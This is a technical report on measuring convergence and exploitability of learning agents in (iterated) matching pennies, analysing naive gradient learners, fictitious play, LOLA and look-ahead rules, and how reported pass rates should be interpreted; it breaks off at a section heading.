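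Player 1's policy against the repeater is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), the same five numbers as tit-for-tat. That policy loses every round to a suitable opponent, so a high score against one opponent is no evidence that a policy is near the equilibrium.

Scores for pairs of policies build on the same idea. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018), in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, calculate how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other's policy stays fixed. If the larger gain is ε, the pair is an ε-equilibrium. The sum of the two gains is called NashConv. Two repeaters who play each other could each gain 0.54, so they form a 0.54-equilibrium with a NashConv of 1.08. A paper should state which measure it reports, because NashConv is twice ε when both players could gain the same amount.

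Exploitability is harder to measure when an agent keeps learning. Lee and colleagues train a neural network to exploit their learning rule over a lifetime of 100 matches, while the rule keeps updating its policy. The exploiter is given the current policy before every match, which makes the test severe. Their exploitability score is the exploiter's return minus what a fair coin-flipper would earn against the same rule, which is zero in IMP. They use this score to check whether training against exploiters makes their rule harder to beat. The trained exploiter may not have found the best way to exploit the rule, so the score is a lower bound on exploitability.

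The prisoner's dilemma has no single value to use as a baseline for exploitability, so Lee and colleagues use tit-for-tat's return instead. Exploitability figures from the two games are therefore not directly comparable.

### Why mean return is a poor measure

The two players' returns in matching pennies always average to zero, so that average can't be used to judge a pair. One player's return is slightly more informative, but it is also zero whenever either player flips a fair coin, however predictable the other is. Averaging over runs removes most of the remaining information, because the matcher is ahead in some runs and the mismatcher in others. Lu and colleagues report a return of 0.0 for two naive learners, for two LOLA learners and for two copies of M-FOS.

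The table shows what happens if both players use the same policy, with γ = 0.9.

| Policy of both players | Matcher's return | Share of heads | Largest distance from one half | Exploitability of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Heads 60% of the time | 0.04 | 60% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Repeats its last choice 80% of the time | 0 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| Random first choice, then alternates | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

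Three of the policy pairs should fail, but only the second does when pairs are judged by return or by share of heads, and it is the least exploitable of the three.

The spread of returns across runs is a better guide than the mean, because one player is usually winning at any given moment when a pair has not settled. Using exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues report a mean return of zero for both kinds of learner, but a standard deviation over 50 runs of 0.37 for naive pairs and 0.02 for LOLA pairs. A small spread is still not enough for a pass, because two repeaters have an expected return of exactly zero in every run, and so do two alternators.

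The spread also depends on how the experimenter measures returns. When two fair coin-flippers play at γ = 0.9, the return from a single episode has a standard deviation of about 0.23 from luck alone. Averaging over a batch of 4,000 episodes reduces this to about 0.004. Readers cannot judge whether a given spread is large unless the paper says whether its returns are exact, averaged over a batch or from single episodes.

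### Distance from one half

The most direct check is to measure how far each of the five probabilities is from one half. If none is more than d away, an opponent's best guess wins with probability at most 1/2 + d, so the opponent can earn at most 2d per round. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore guarantees an exploitability of 0.1 or less. Actual exploitability can be well below the limit. For example, if a player chooses heads with probability 0.6 after a round of two heads and 0.5 otherwise, the limit is 0.2, but the strongest opponent, a matcher who always plays heads, earns only about 0.11 per round in the long run.

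The average distance over the five situations is a much less reliable guide to exploitability than the largest distance. Suppose a player flips a fair coin except after two heads, when it always plays heads. Its average distance is 0.1, the same as for the player who plays heads 60% of the time in every situation. But a matcher can play heads every round, and once both coins show heads, the matcher will win every round from then on. At γ = 0.9, the first player's exploitability is 0.82, four times that of the 60% player.

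Distance can also be too strict, because it counts probabilities that have no effect on play. A player who always plays heads never reaches the two situations that follow its own tails, so its probabilities there change its distance but not its exploitability. The two measures work best together, since exploitability measures how much payoff a player can lose through an error and distance shows where the error is.

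Many papers turn distance into a pass rate by choosing a tolerance and counting how many policies fall inside it. The result depends heavily on whether they count single probabilities or complete policies. Under the normal starting values described above, a single untrained probability has a 31% chance of lying within 0.1 of one half, but the chance that all five do is 0.3%. The pass rate for single probabilities can therefore be substantial even when almost no complete policy passes.

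### What LOLA's "% Nash" counts

The best-known pass rates in this literature are those Foerster and colleagues report for pairs of LOLA learners in IMP, 98.8% with exact gradients and 93.2% with sampled ones. They describe these figures as the probability of agents playing the Nash equilibrium at the end of 50 training runs. They give no tolerance in the paper, its appendix, or the README they released with their code.

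It is also unclear what they counted to get 98.8%. It cannot be a share of the 50 runs, because 49 runs would be 98% and 50 would be 100%. It could be 247 out of 250, the number of runs times the five situations. A figure for the dilemma in the same table also suggests that they counted situations. Naive learners with sampled gradients defect almost all the time there, with an average return of −1.98 and no spread between runs, yet their score for tit-for-tat is 20.0%. If two players always defect, both make tit-for-tat's choice in only one of the five situations, the round after mutual defection.

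The percentages therefore probably give the share of situations in which both players were close to the target, but this is a guess. Seven of the table's eight percentages are multiples of 1/250, but 81.0% is not.

If the guess is right, 98.8% means that three situations were off, spread over one to three runs. Likewise, 93.2% means that 17 were off, in anywhere from 4 to 17 runs, so between 33 and 46 of the 50 runs (66% to 92%) would have ended at the equilibrium in every situation. LOLA's advantage over naive learning would hold under any of these readings, since the naive pairs score 0% and 13.2% on the same measure, but the exact pass rate is much less certain.

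### The last policy or the average one

A report of a pass should also state whether the experimenter scored the last iterate, which is the policy at the end of training, or the time average, which is the average of all the policies during training. The two can differ greatly in matching pennies. Srinivasan and colleagues plot learning rules whose current policies cycle around the equilibrium while their averages converge to it. Theory guarantees this convergence of the averages for several methods in two-player zero-sum games.

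A converging average is useful for computing an equilibrium, but it is weak evidence that the agents have settled. Suppose a learner's probability of heads is 0.9 after every odd update and 0.1 after every even one. Its average is 0.5, but an opponent who knows the current policy can earn 0.8 per round throughout. Agents play their current policies, so a claim about stable behaviour should be based on the last iterate.

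An average policy is also awkward to define in a repeated game. If a learner always plays heads for half of its training and tails for the other half, averaging its five probabilities gives a fair coin in every situation. Choosing one of the two old policies at random for each episode instead gives a player whose first move is unpredictable but whose later moves all repeat it, with an exploitability of 0.9 at γ = 0.9. Srinivasan and colleagues note that computing an average policy for larger agents can mean storing a lot of past data.

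The final policy alone can also be misleading. As a player circles the equilibrium, its probability of heads passes through one half twice per cycle, and training may stop at one of these points. Measuring distance or exploitability over a long final stretch of updates and reporting the worst value addresses this problem. If the pair has settled, the worst value should be close to the final value.

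### A checklist for a reported pass

- The paper gives the discount factor, the step size and whether the step size applies to the total or the normalised return. If the discount factor differs between IMP and the IPD, it also gives a result at a shared value.
- Both seats count towards the score.
- The starting policies are random and not all close to one half, and the paper reports how untrained policies score on the same measure.
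- The pass rate has a stated tolerance and a stated unit. Complete runs, with both players inside the tolerance in all five situations, are the safest unit.
- There is an exploitability figure as well as a return, and the exploiter remembers at least as many rounds as the policy under test.
- The score comes from the policies the agents actually hold, over many late updates. A time average is only an extra.
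- The number of independent training runs is large enough to rule out a failure rate that would matter.

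## The baseline run with independent policy gradient

Two naive learners do not settle in matching pennies. They circle the equilibrium, and with any fixed step size they also drift away from it. This is why Foerster and colleagues' naive pairs mostly failed to settle. A short calculation for players with a single probability each shows that the learning rule causes the problem and that tuning the step size can't fix it.

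### Why the pair circles

Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play heads. Then a = 2p − 1 and b = 2q − 1 measure how far each player leans towards heads, where 1 means always heads, −1 means always tails, and 0 is a fair coin. Player 1, the matcher, has an average payoff of ab, and player 2 has −ab. A player's exploitability is the absolute value of its lean, since a best response to a lean of 0.2 earns 0.2 per round.

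The slope of ab with respect to a is b, and the slope of −ab with respect to b is −a. Each player's update therefore depends only on the other's leaning. If both lean towards heads, player 1 moves further towards heads and player 2 moves towards tails. Once player 2 favours tails, player 1 starts moving towards tails. Once player 1 also favours tails, player 2 moves back towards heads.

With infinitely small steps, a changes at rate b, and b changes at rate −a. The squared distance from the equilibrium, a² + b², then changes at rate 2ab − 2ab = 0, so the pair (a, b) moves on a circle. When one player's probability is one half, the other's is as far from one half as it gets. The player at one half is then changing fastest, because its rate of change equals in size the other's distance from one half.

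The return curve hardly shows any of this. On a circle of radius 0.2, each player's exploitability reaches 0.2 twice per revolution, but player 1's return never exceeds 0.02. Garrido-Merchán gives a similar example from rock-paper-scissors, in which two learners move steadily away from the equilibrium while their win rate against each other stays flat.

Papers usually state the result in terms of eigenvalues. A matrix maps the pair's displacement from the equilibrium, (a, b), to its velocity under the learning rule, which here is (b, −a). The pair moves away from the equilibrium if the matrix's eigenvalues have a positive real part, moves closer if the real part is negative, and rotates if they have an imaginary part. In matching pennies the eigenvalues are i and −i, which have no real part, so the pair circles the equilibrium without moving closer or farther away.

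Singh and colleagues found when this happens in two-action games generally. Let u be player 1's total payoff in the two cells where the choices match, minus its total in the other two, and let u′ be the same for player 2. If the players adjust their probabilities directly, the eigenvalues are the two square roots of uu′. They are imaginary if one player gains from matching and the other from mismatching. In matching pennies, u is 4 and u′ is −4, which gives 4i and −4i. (The factor of 4 appears because a and b run over a range twice as wide as p and q.)

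### Why finite steps make it worse

Real learners take steps of some size d. If both players update at the same time, the rule is

a ← a + d·b

b ← b − d·a

and the new squared distance is (a + db)² + (b − da)² = (1 + d²)(a² + b²). Each step leaves the circle along a tangent, so it always lands outside. Letcher (2018), in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, makes the same change of variables and concludes that the players diverge at every positive learning rate.

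At d = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per update. A pair that starts at distance 0.2 reaches distance 1 after about 320 updates, or roughly five turns. At that distance the circle touches the edges of the permitted range, where a player always chooses the same side. At d = 0.01, reaching distance 1 takes about 32,000 updates and 51 turns. A smaller step therefore delays the divergence without preventing it. It can also hide the divergence, because a run of 1,000 updates at d = 0.01 would end at distance 0.21, which could easily be mistaken for stability.

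The worked example of two naive learners in the report's first section used a step of 0.1 in p and q, which is equivalent to d = 0.4. The squared distance in that example rose by 16% each time, from 0.04 to 0.0464 and then to 0.0538.

Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the spiral can't keep growing. If the learners clip their probabilities, the pair of probabilities slides along an edge until the gradient points inwards again, then swings out to the next edge. It ends up on a loop close to the circle of radius 1, and each player comes close to both pure choices every time around the loop.

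*Agentic Markets* (2025) shows the outward spiral at a step size of 0.05. It also cites a 2003 result by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that, in some games, no "uncoupled" learning rule converges to the equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player's updates do not depend on the other player's payoffs, which is true of naive learners. The result does not rule out convergence in matching pennies, where some other uncoupled rules do converge. *Agentic Markets* also proves that gradient learners can miss an equilibrium even when it requires no randomising. In an extended version of matching pennies with a single strict equilibrium (one where any player who changes strategy alone does worse), they fail to reach it from some starting points.

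### Log-odds, unequal rates and taking turns

Three common variations in the setup change the path the two players' policies take. The equilibrium stays the same because in each case a player's gradient at one half is still zero only when the other player is also at one half.

Learners that store log-odds slow down as they approach a pure strategy. With infinitely small steps, they follow closed curves that never touch the edges of the strategy space. These curves are convex when drawn in log-odds, so a finite step along the tangent lands outside the curve. The choice of parameters also changes the effective step size. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) uses a steep version of the log-odds conversion and gets eigenvalues of ±100i in matching pennies, compared with ±4i for plain probabilities. The pair therefore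 circles the equilibrium 25 times as fast for the same nominal step size. With simultaneous updates, a step size of 0.01 would double the squared distance from the equilibrium at every update near it.

Researchers have found similar loops in the replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which an action's probability grows in proportion to how much better than average it performs. In the ordinary version, a different measure of distance stays constant, the sum of the two players' Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) analyses a log-linear variant in which the pair traces exact circles in log-odds, and circles of all sizes take the same time to complete.

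If the two players have different step sizes, d₁ and d₂, the circle becomes an ellipse. Chasnov and colleagues found that it stretches along the faster player's axis. A player who learns four times as fast as its opponent moves twice as far from a probability of one half, so it is more exploitable at its extremes. With simultaneous updates, the ellipse's squared size still grows by a factor of 1 + d₁d₂ per update.

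Taking turns makes more difference. Suppose player 1 updates first and player 2 responds to player 1's new leaning:

a ← a + d·b

b ← b − d·(new a)

The quantity a² + b² + d·ab then stays exactly constant, and for d below 2 the pair remains on a slightly tilted ellipse. At d = 0.1, a pair that starts with player 1 at one half and player 2 at a leaning of 0.2 stays between about 0.195 and 0.205 from the point where both players are at one half. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved more generally that alternating gradient learners in zero-sum games stay bounded and cycle, and that each player's regret stays bounded. Regret is how much more a player would have earned with the best fixed choice in hindsight.

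Two papers from 2025 extend this work, though neither makes the current policies settle. Nan and Iyengar (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, study players whose strategies must remain valid probabilities. If the equilibrium gives every action a positive probability and the step is small enough, the error of the average strategies under alternating updates shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates. Their numerical analysis suggests that the rate for simultaneous updates is only 1/√T, so a hundred times as many updates would reduce the error about tenfold instead of a hundredfold. *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) uses the known geometry of the alternating orbit to compute the equilibria from a finite number of updates while the players continue to cycle, without waiting for an average to converge.

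Reports of a naive baseline should state whether the agents update simultaneously or in turn, because agents that take turns can look much more stable, although neither pair settles.

### Average payoffs converge, but the policies do not

Singh and colleagues proved that, with infinitely small steps, either the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or only the average payoffs approach the payoffs of such an equilibrium.

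In matching pennies, the second case holds for every pair that doesn't start exactly at the equilibrium. On a circle, a is a cosine and b is a sine, up to sign. Over a full turn, a, b and their product each average zero, so the average payoff equals the payoff at the centre. A pair that starts in a corner of the permitted range, more than 1 from the centre, first hits an edge. It slides along the edge to the point where the circle of radius 1 touches it, then stays on that circle. If the starting probabilities are uniformly random, this happens to about 21% of pairs.

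Singh and colleagues extend the result to finite steps with a learning rate that shrinks over time, for example in proportion to 1/k^(2/3) at update k, though they only sketch the proof. If d starts at 0.1 and shrinks on this schedule, the distance from the equilibrium grows by less than 2%, however long training lasts. But the distance never falls, and the pair keeps circling the equilibrium because the step sizes add up to infinity.

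This is little help to someone who trains an agent and then deploys its final policy. If training stops at a random moment on the circle of radius 1, Player 1's exploitability averages about 0.64 and has an even chance of exceeding 0.7. Player 1's probability of heads has about a 13% chance of being within 0.1 of one half, but both players' probabilities can't be that close to one half at the same time.

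The average payoff is also misleading because it only measures player 1 against the opponent it trained with. Player 1 won and lost equally during training because player 2 was always following it round the circle at the same speed. A new opponent who has observed player 1's final policy can pick the winning side and stay there.

### Fictitious play

Under fictitious play, a rule from the 1950s, a player's average play and current policy differ even more sharply. Each player counts the opponent's past choices, treats the observed frequencies as the opponent's strategy, and plays a best response. The best response is nearly always a pure strategy, so anyone who knows the rule and the record of play can predict a player's next choice.

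Garrido-Merchán ran this rule on matching pennies for 20,000 rounds. Both players kept switching between heads and tails, in runs of increasing length. By the end, each had played heads in 50.25% of rounds, close to the equilibrium share of 50%. Yet the policy at every step had an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. He concludes that reporting the last checkpoint from such a run means reporting its worst output.

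Robinson proved in 1951 that the shares converge in every two-player zero-sum game, not just matching pennies, though they can fail to converge in other games.

The problem remains when the players take turns. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) proves a lower bound on the regret of alternating fictitious play in matching pennies that holds under any tie-breaking rule.

### What memory does to naive learners

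Everything so far concerns players with a single probability each, while agents in the iterated game usually have five. Close to the equilibrium, this makes surprisingly little difference at first. Write a₀ and b₀ for the two players' leanings in the first round, and a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄ for their leanings after each of the four outcomes. Each outcome comes up in about a quarter of later rounds, so player 1's total return is approximately

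V₁ ≈ a₀b₀ + [γ / (4(1 − γ))] · (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄)

Each product has the same form as ab in the memoryless game. The players' policies therefore move in five separate circles at once, one for each situation.

The factor in square brackets sets the speed of four of them. It is 6 at γ = 0.96 and 2.25 at γ = 0.9. For learners that store log-odds, follow the total return and use a step size of 1, each update near the equilibrium multiplies the squared distance in each of those four situations by 3.25 at γ = 0.96 and by about 1.32 at γ = 0.9. This fits Foerster and colleagues' finding that learning was more stable at the lower γ. With Lu and colleagues' step size of 0.1, the multiplier at γ = 0.96 is only 1.02, so their naive baseline may behave quite differently from that of Lee and colleagues, who used a step size of 1, although neither settles.

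The circles are only approximately separate. A bias toward heads or tails after one outcome changes how often the other outcomes occur, which changes the slopes in those situations. Fujimoto and colleagues worked out this effect for players who remember one round and care about their long-run average payoff. They found independent circles to a first approximation. The next terms in the expansion link the situations, and with them the system no longer has the kind of conserved quantity that keeps memoryless learners on a closed curve.

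In Fujimoto and colleagues' simulations of matching pennies, the players' strategies circled for a while and then drifted outwards. The simulations closely approximated infinitely small steps, so the tangent steps described earlier did not cause this divergence, and a smaller learning rate would not remove it. Fujimoto and colleagues support the result with a local approximation and simulations, but they do not prove that every starting point leads outwards. They saw the same pattern with longer memories and in games with three and four actions.

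Far from the equilibrium, the players approach a heteroclinic cycle, in which they linger near one almost deterministic policy, move quickly to another, and linger there. Their path is also very sensitive to where it starts. Fujimoto and colleagues started one run with all the probabilities at 0.8 and another with one of them changed to 0.801. The two runs stayed close until about time 320, separated over the next 40 units and soon had little in common. We can therefore infer little from a single training run about where another run of the same learners will be at the same update.

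Memory also weakens the guarantee about averages. Singh and colleagues' theorem does not cover players whose policies have several probabilities, and Fujimoto and colleagues note that heteroclinic cycles generally fail to converge even on average. Someone who plans to deploy a time-averaged policy cannot assume the result for memoryless players carries over.

The pair can do better if only one player has a memory. *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium in Learning* (2023) studies a player who remembers one round against a player who remembers nothing, and finds learning paths that lead to an equilibrium. For example, suppose player 1, the matcher, copies player 2's last coin with probability 0.6. If player 2 has no memory and a leaning of b, player 1's average leaning is 0.2b, and player 2's long-run payoff is −0.2b² per round. Player 2 loses by leaning either way,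 so its gradient pulls it towards playing each side half the time.

Once player 2 reaches that point, neither player can gain by changing policy, given that player 2 cannot use past rounds. But player 1 is not playing at random, so an opponent with a memory could win 60% of rounds by choosing the opposite of its own last coin. A stable result between players with unequal memories may therefore be an equilibrium only because one of them cannot detect a pattern in the other's play.

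### What sampling noise adds

With exact gradients, two naive learners that start precisely at the equilibrium stay there. With sampled gradients, they don't. Suppose each player estimates its slope from N independent rounds. Near the equilibrium, the estimate has a variance of about 1/N, and the expected squared distance after a simultaneous update is

(1 + d²)(a² + b²) + 2d²/N

The last term is positive even when a and b are both zero. At d = 0.1 with batches of 4,000 rounds, a pair that starts exactly at the equilibrium reaches an expected squared distance of 1 after about 760 updates, if we ignore the edges. With batches of ten rounds, it takes about 180 updates. The number of updates grows only with the logarithm of the batch size.

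Noise would drive the players away from the equilibrium on average even without the growth from finite steps. In *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) add continuous random shocks to the circling motion. The average squared distance from the equilibrium then grows in proportion to the variance of the noise and the time elapsed. Random fluctuations sometimes bring the players closer to the equilibrium, but the average time they take to get closer than they started is infinite. The paper also considers a game in which each player's own payoff pulls it towards the equilibrium. There, the same noise leaves the players fluctuating in a small region around the equilibrium, so the steady growth in the first case comes from the lack of that pull.

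They also prove a version for discrete updates with a constant learning rate, which is closer to how people train agents. The average distance, measured in a way that suits the learning rule, again grows without limit. The proof requires an unbounded range of actions or parameters, so it applies better to learners that store log-odds than to learners that clip their probabilities.

Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, reach a stronger conclusion for a family of rules called "follow the regularized leader". Such a learner adds up what each action would have earned so far and plays a smoothed best response to the totals. Without noise, two such learners playing matching pennies cycle at a constant distance from the equilibrium. With noise in every direction, however weak, each player in any game comes arbitrarily close to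 a pure strategy in finite time. Cauvin et al. also prove that, with most standard smoothing methods, the learners can converge only to pure Nash equilibria. Matching pennies has none, so these learners can't converge in that game.

These learners tend to wander near the edges without getting stuck there, switching between playing almost always heads and almost always tails. Once they are close to an edge, their average time to return to the middle is infinite. These results assume continuous time and noise that never fades. An experimenter can limit the wandering by shrinking the learning rate quickly enough, but as with exact gradients, this only slows the players down wherever they are.

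## Learners that anticipate the opponent's next update

Naive learners circle the equilibrium of matching pennies because each responds to its opponent's current policy, which has changed by the next update. A learner can correct for this by predicting the opponent's next update and responding to that. LOLA, the best-known rule of this kind, is also designed to influence what the opponent learns. Pairs of LOLA agents settle in matching pennies, but pairs that only predict would too, so the result is not evidence that influencing the opponent matters.

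### The LOLA update

A naive learner increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return at the two current policies. A LOLA agent increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the opponent's next learning step. It assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, so the predicted step is

Δθ₂ = h · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

where h is the look-ahead rate, the size of the learning step that the agent assumes its opponent will take. If the step is small, the return after it is approximately

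V₁ + Σⱼ Δθ₂ⱼ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ⱼ

where the sum runs over the numbers in the opponent's policy. Both factors in the sum depend on player 1's own policy. Foerster and colleagues differentiate only the predicted step and treat the other factor as a constant. With d for player 1's own step size, their update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + d · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + d · h · Σⱼ (∂V₁/∂θ₂ⱼ) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ⱼ)

Without the last term, this is the naive update. In the last term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ⱼ is how fast player 1's return would rise if the opponent increased θ₂ⱼ. The second derivative is how much a change in player 1's policy would alter the opponent's incentive to increase θ₂ⱼ. Their product therefore moves player 1 towards policies that make the opponent learn something useful to player 1. This is called opponent shaping.

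A LOLA agent needs much more information about its opponent than a naive learner does. With exact gradients, it requires the opponent's policy and payoffs. The sampled version estimates the derivatives from play, but Foerster and colleagues still give each agent the opponent's true policy. They also describe a version that infers the policy from the opponent's recent moves, but they report results for it only in the Coin Game. Their sampled results in matching pennies therefore show that LOLA works with noisy gradients, but not that it works without access to the opponent's policy.

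### LOLA in one-shot matching pennies

Let a and b again be the two players' leanings towards heads, so that player 1's return is ab and player 2's is −ab. Player 1's slope is b. Its return rises with b at rate a, and the second derivative of player 2's return is −1, so the LOLA correction is −ha. The same calculation for player 2 gives a slope of −a and a correction of −hb. The updates are

a ← a + d(b − ha)

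b ← b + d(−a − hb)

The b in the first line and the −a in the second make the pair rotate, as they do for naive learners. The corrections shrink each player's leaning towards zero. Each update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by

(1 − dh)² + d²

The pair spirals inwards if this is below 1, which requires d(1 + h²) < 2h.

At d = 0.1 and h = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.9125. A pair that starts 0.2 from the equilibrium gets within 0.01 of it after about 65 updates, or slightly more than one turn around it. Two naive learners with the same step size would be about 0.28 away by then.

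At d = 0.1, the look-ahead rate h must be above about 0.05 to overcome the outward drift of the finite steps and below about 20 to avoid overshooting. Convergence is fastest at h = 10, where each update reduces the distance tenfold. This rate makes no sense as a forecast, because when player 1's leaning is 0.2, it implies that player 2's leaning will change by 2, the full width of the permitted range. The update still works because the return is linear in each player's leaning.

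In practice, h controls how strongly the rule damps the rotation and need not match the opponent's actual learning rate. Letcher notes that if agents use the opponent's true learning rate and that rate is small, LOLA is almost identical to naive learning. He suggests setting the look-ahead rate higher, for example to 1. With both d and h at 0.1, the pair would need about 600 updates to cover the distance they cover in 65 at h = 0.5.

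### Self-play in the iterated game

The table shows how Foerster and colleagues' naive and LOLA pairs ended their 50 training runs on IMP.

| Learners | Gradients | Share at the equilibrium | Standard deviation of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exact | 0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA | Exact | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive | Sampled | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA | Sampled | 93.2% | 0.06 |

It is unclear exactly what the shares count, but the difference is too large for this to matter much. With exact gradients, the naive learners ended close to deterministic policies, as expected of pairs that spiral outwards, while the LOLA agents ended with probabilities near one half.

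The naive learners look better with sampled gradients, which is surprising because noise should push them further from the equilibrium. One possible reason is that the sampled learners moved slowly, with a policy step size of only 0.005, so some may still have been near their starting points when training stopped.

Sampling makes LOLA's results somewhat worse, probably because the policies keep fluctuating around the equilibrium. In the one-shot game with d = 0.1 and h = 0.5, noise in the ordinary gradient would keep the pair of policies an average of about 0.008 from the equilibrium with batches of 4,000 rounds, and about 0.15 with batches of ten. Noise in the estimated correction would increase both distances.

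The low discount factor of 0.9 may have been essential to LOLA's success, because γ sets the effective rates in the four situations after the first round. For learners that store log-odds and follow the total return, a nominal rate of 1 becomes about 0.56 at γ = 0.9 and 1.5 at γ = 0.96. Letcher, following Foerster and colleagues, sets both the step size and the look-ahead rate to 1 in his setup for IMP. With these settings, the learners spiral inwards at γ = 0.9, where each update reduces the squared distance by about 22%, but not at γ = 0.96, where each update nearly quadruples it. They stop spiralling inwards at a γ of about 0.94.

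This is only a local approximation, but it suggests that whether LOLA settles in IMP depends on the settings. At the discount factor used for the prisoner's dilemma, the same agents would probably have needed smaller learning rates to settle.

Foerster and colleagues suggest that LOLA succeeds because its agents take into account how the opponent's next step will affect them. An agent that exploits its opponent's deviation from the equilibrium earns more now but becomes easier to exploit after that step. The algebra supports this explanation, but an agent can anticipate the opponent's next step without trying to influence it.

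### Anticipation without shaping

Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, proposed such a rule seven years before LOLA. Each player predicts the opponent's next gradient step, treats the predicted policy as given, and follows its own gradient against that policy:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + d · ∂V₁/∂θ₁, with the slope taken at (θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Under the look-ahead rule, player 1 in matching pennies predicts that player 2's leaning will move from b to b − ha. The slope of player 1's payoff against the predicted policy is b − ha, so its update is d(b − ha), the same as LOLA's.

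Zhang and Lesser proved that two players who follow this rule converge to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player, two-action game, if the steps are infinitely small and the look-ahead rate is small enough. In matching pennies, the eigenvalues are −h ± i, so the players' strategies still rotate around the equilibrium but also move towards it. In games where the players' interests are less opposed, too high a look-ahead rate can lead them to a point that is not an equilibrium.

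They also state that a pair converges if one player looks ahead and the other is a naive learner. With finite steps in matching pennies, this requires h to be greater than d. At d = 0.1 and h = 0.5, the distance falls from 0.2 to 0.01 in about 150 updates, compared with 65 if both players look ahead. A naive learner can therefore settle at one half because of its partner, so a mixed pair passing the test is weak evidence about either rule alone.

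The basic look-ahead rule requires the opponent's policy and gradient, but Zhang and Lesser developed a practical version that needs only the player's own rewards. It estimates each action's value from play, then subtracts from each action's gradient an amount proportional to both the gradient's size and the action's current probability. This works because the look-ahead correction in a two-action game depends only on the player's own policy, and in matching pennies it is −ha.

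They tested this version on matching pennies, starting one player at a 10% chance of choosing its first action and the other at 90%. Both probabilities converged to one half over 20,000 iterations. The step size shrank during training, but that alone would not have brought naive learners closer to the equilibrium. Learners can therefore settle in this game without observing the opponent's policy.

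### Why matching pennies cannot separate the two

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, write out what LOLA's update would be if nothing were dropped from the derivative. It consists of the naive gradient and two corrections:

- **Anticipation:** h · Σⱼ (∂V₂/∂θ₂ⱼ) · (∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂ⱼ)
- **Shaping:** h · Σⱼ (∂V₁/∂θ₂ⱼ) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ⱼ)

To a first approximation, the look-ahead rule uses only the anticipation term, while LOLA as Foerster and colleagues published it uses only the shaping term. Letcher and colleagues keep both terms, as does a later sampled version of LOLA, so "LOLA" can refer to different updates in different papers.

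In a two-player zero-sum game, V₂ = −V₁. If we replace V₂ with −V₁ in either correction, we get

−h · Σⱼ (∂V₁/∂θ₂ⱼ) · (∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂ⱼ)

The two corrections are therefore equal at every pair of policies, whatever the number of actions or the length of memory. Each is −h/2 times the gradient of the squared length of the opponent's slope, so both move a player towards policies that give the opponent less to gain by changing.

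In one-shot matching pennies, player 1's return after player 2's predicted step is

a(b − ha) = ab − ha²

The square appears because player 1's leaning determines both how far player 2 will move and how much that move reduces player 1's payoff. The first effect produces the shaping term and the second produces the anticipation term, and each contributes −ha to the gradient. Together they give a correction of −2ha, the same as doubling the look-ahead rate. At d = 0.1 and h = 0.5, the full version would need about 30 updates instead of 65.

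Foerster and colleagues would therefore have got the same results in IMP, apart from sampling noise, if they had run the look-ahead rule instead of LOLA with the same rates. Playing LOLA against other kinds of learner in this game would not distinguish the two rules either, because they make the same update whoever the opponent is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players' returns do not sum to zero, Letcher and colleagues found that LOLA pairs mostly learned tit-for-tat, while look-ahead pairs mostly defected.

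Letcher proved that, in two-player games with a constant total payoff, the full version of LOLA is identical to symplectic gradient adjustment, a rule that contains no model of an opponent. Symplectic gradient adjustment treats all the players' policies as a single system and damps its rotation. Passing the matching pennies test is therefore evidence that a learning rule damps rotation, which it can do without representing the other player as a learner.

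These rules are easy to confuse. In 2019, Florian Schäfer and Anima Anandkumar claimed that a simplified form of their method, competitive gradient descent, was the same as LOLA. In *COLA* (2022), Willi, Letcher and colleagues proved that the simplified form is the look-ahead rule, which has no shaping term. In a zero-sum game, an experiment could have revealed the mistake only through the size of the correction.

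A small change to matching pennies can make the learning rules behave differently. One of Letcher's examples is equivalent to matching pennies in which each player also gains 1 when the other shows tails and loses 1 when the other shows heads.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −2, 2 | 2, 0 |

Neither player controls its own extra payment, so the naive gradients are unchanged and the only equilibrium is still for both to flip fair coins. The look-ahead rule converges to this equilibrium, but full LOLA does not. Player 2 does better when player 1 shows tails, and player 1 tends to follow player 2's leaning because it is rewarded for matching, so player 2 leans towards tails. With both rates at 0.1, player 1 ends up playing heads about 46% of the time and player 2 about 44%. They earn 0.12 and 0.07 per round,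 compared with zero at the equilibrium.

This modified game is not zero-sum, and both players do better if both show tails more often. LOLA does worse than the look-ahead rule here when judged by distance from one half, although both players earn more under LOLA.

### The false assumption and the lost fixed points

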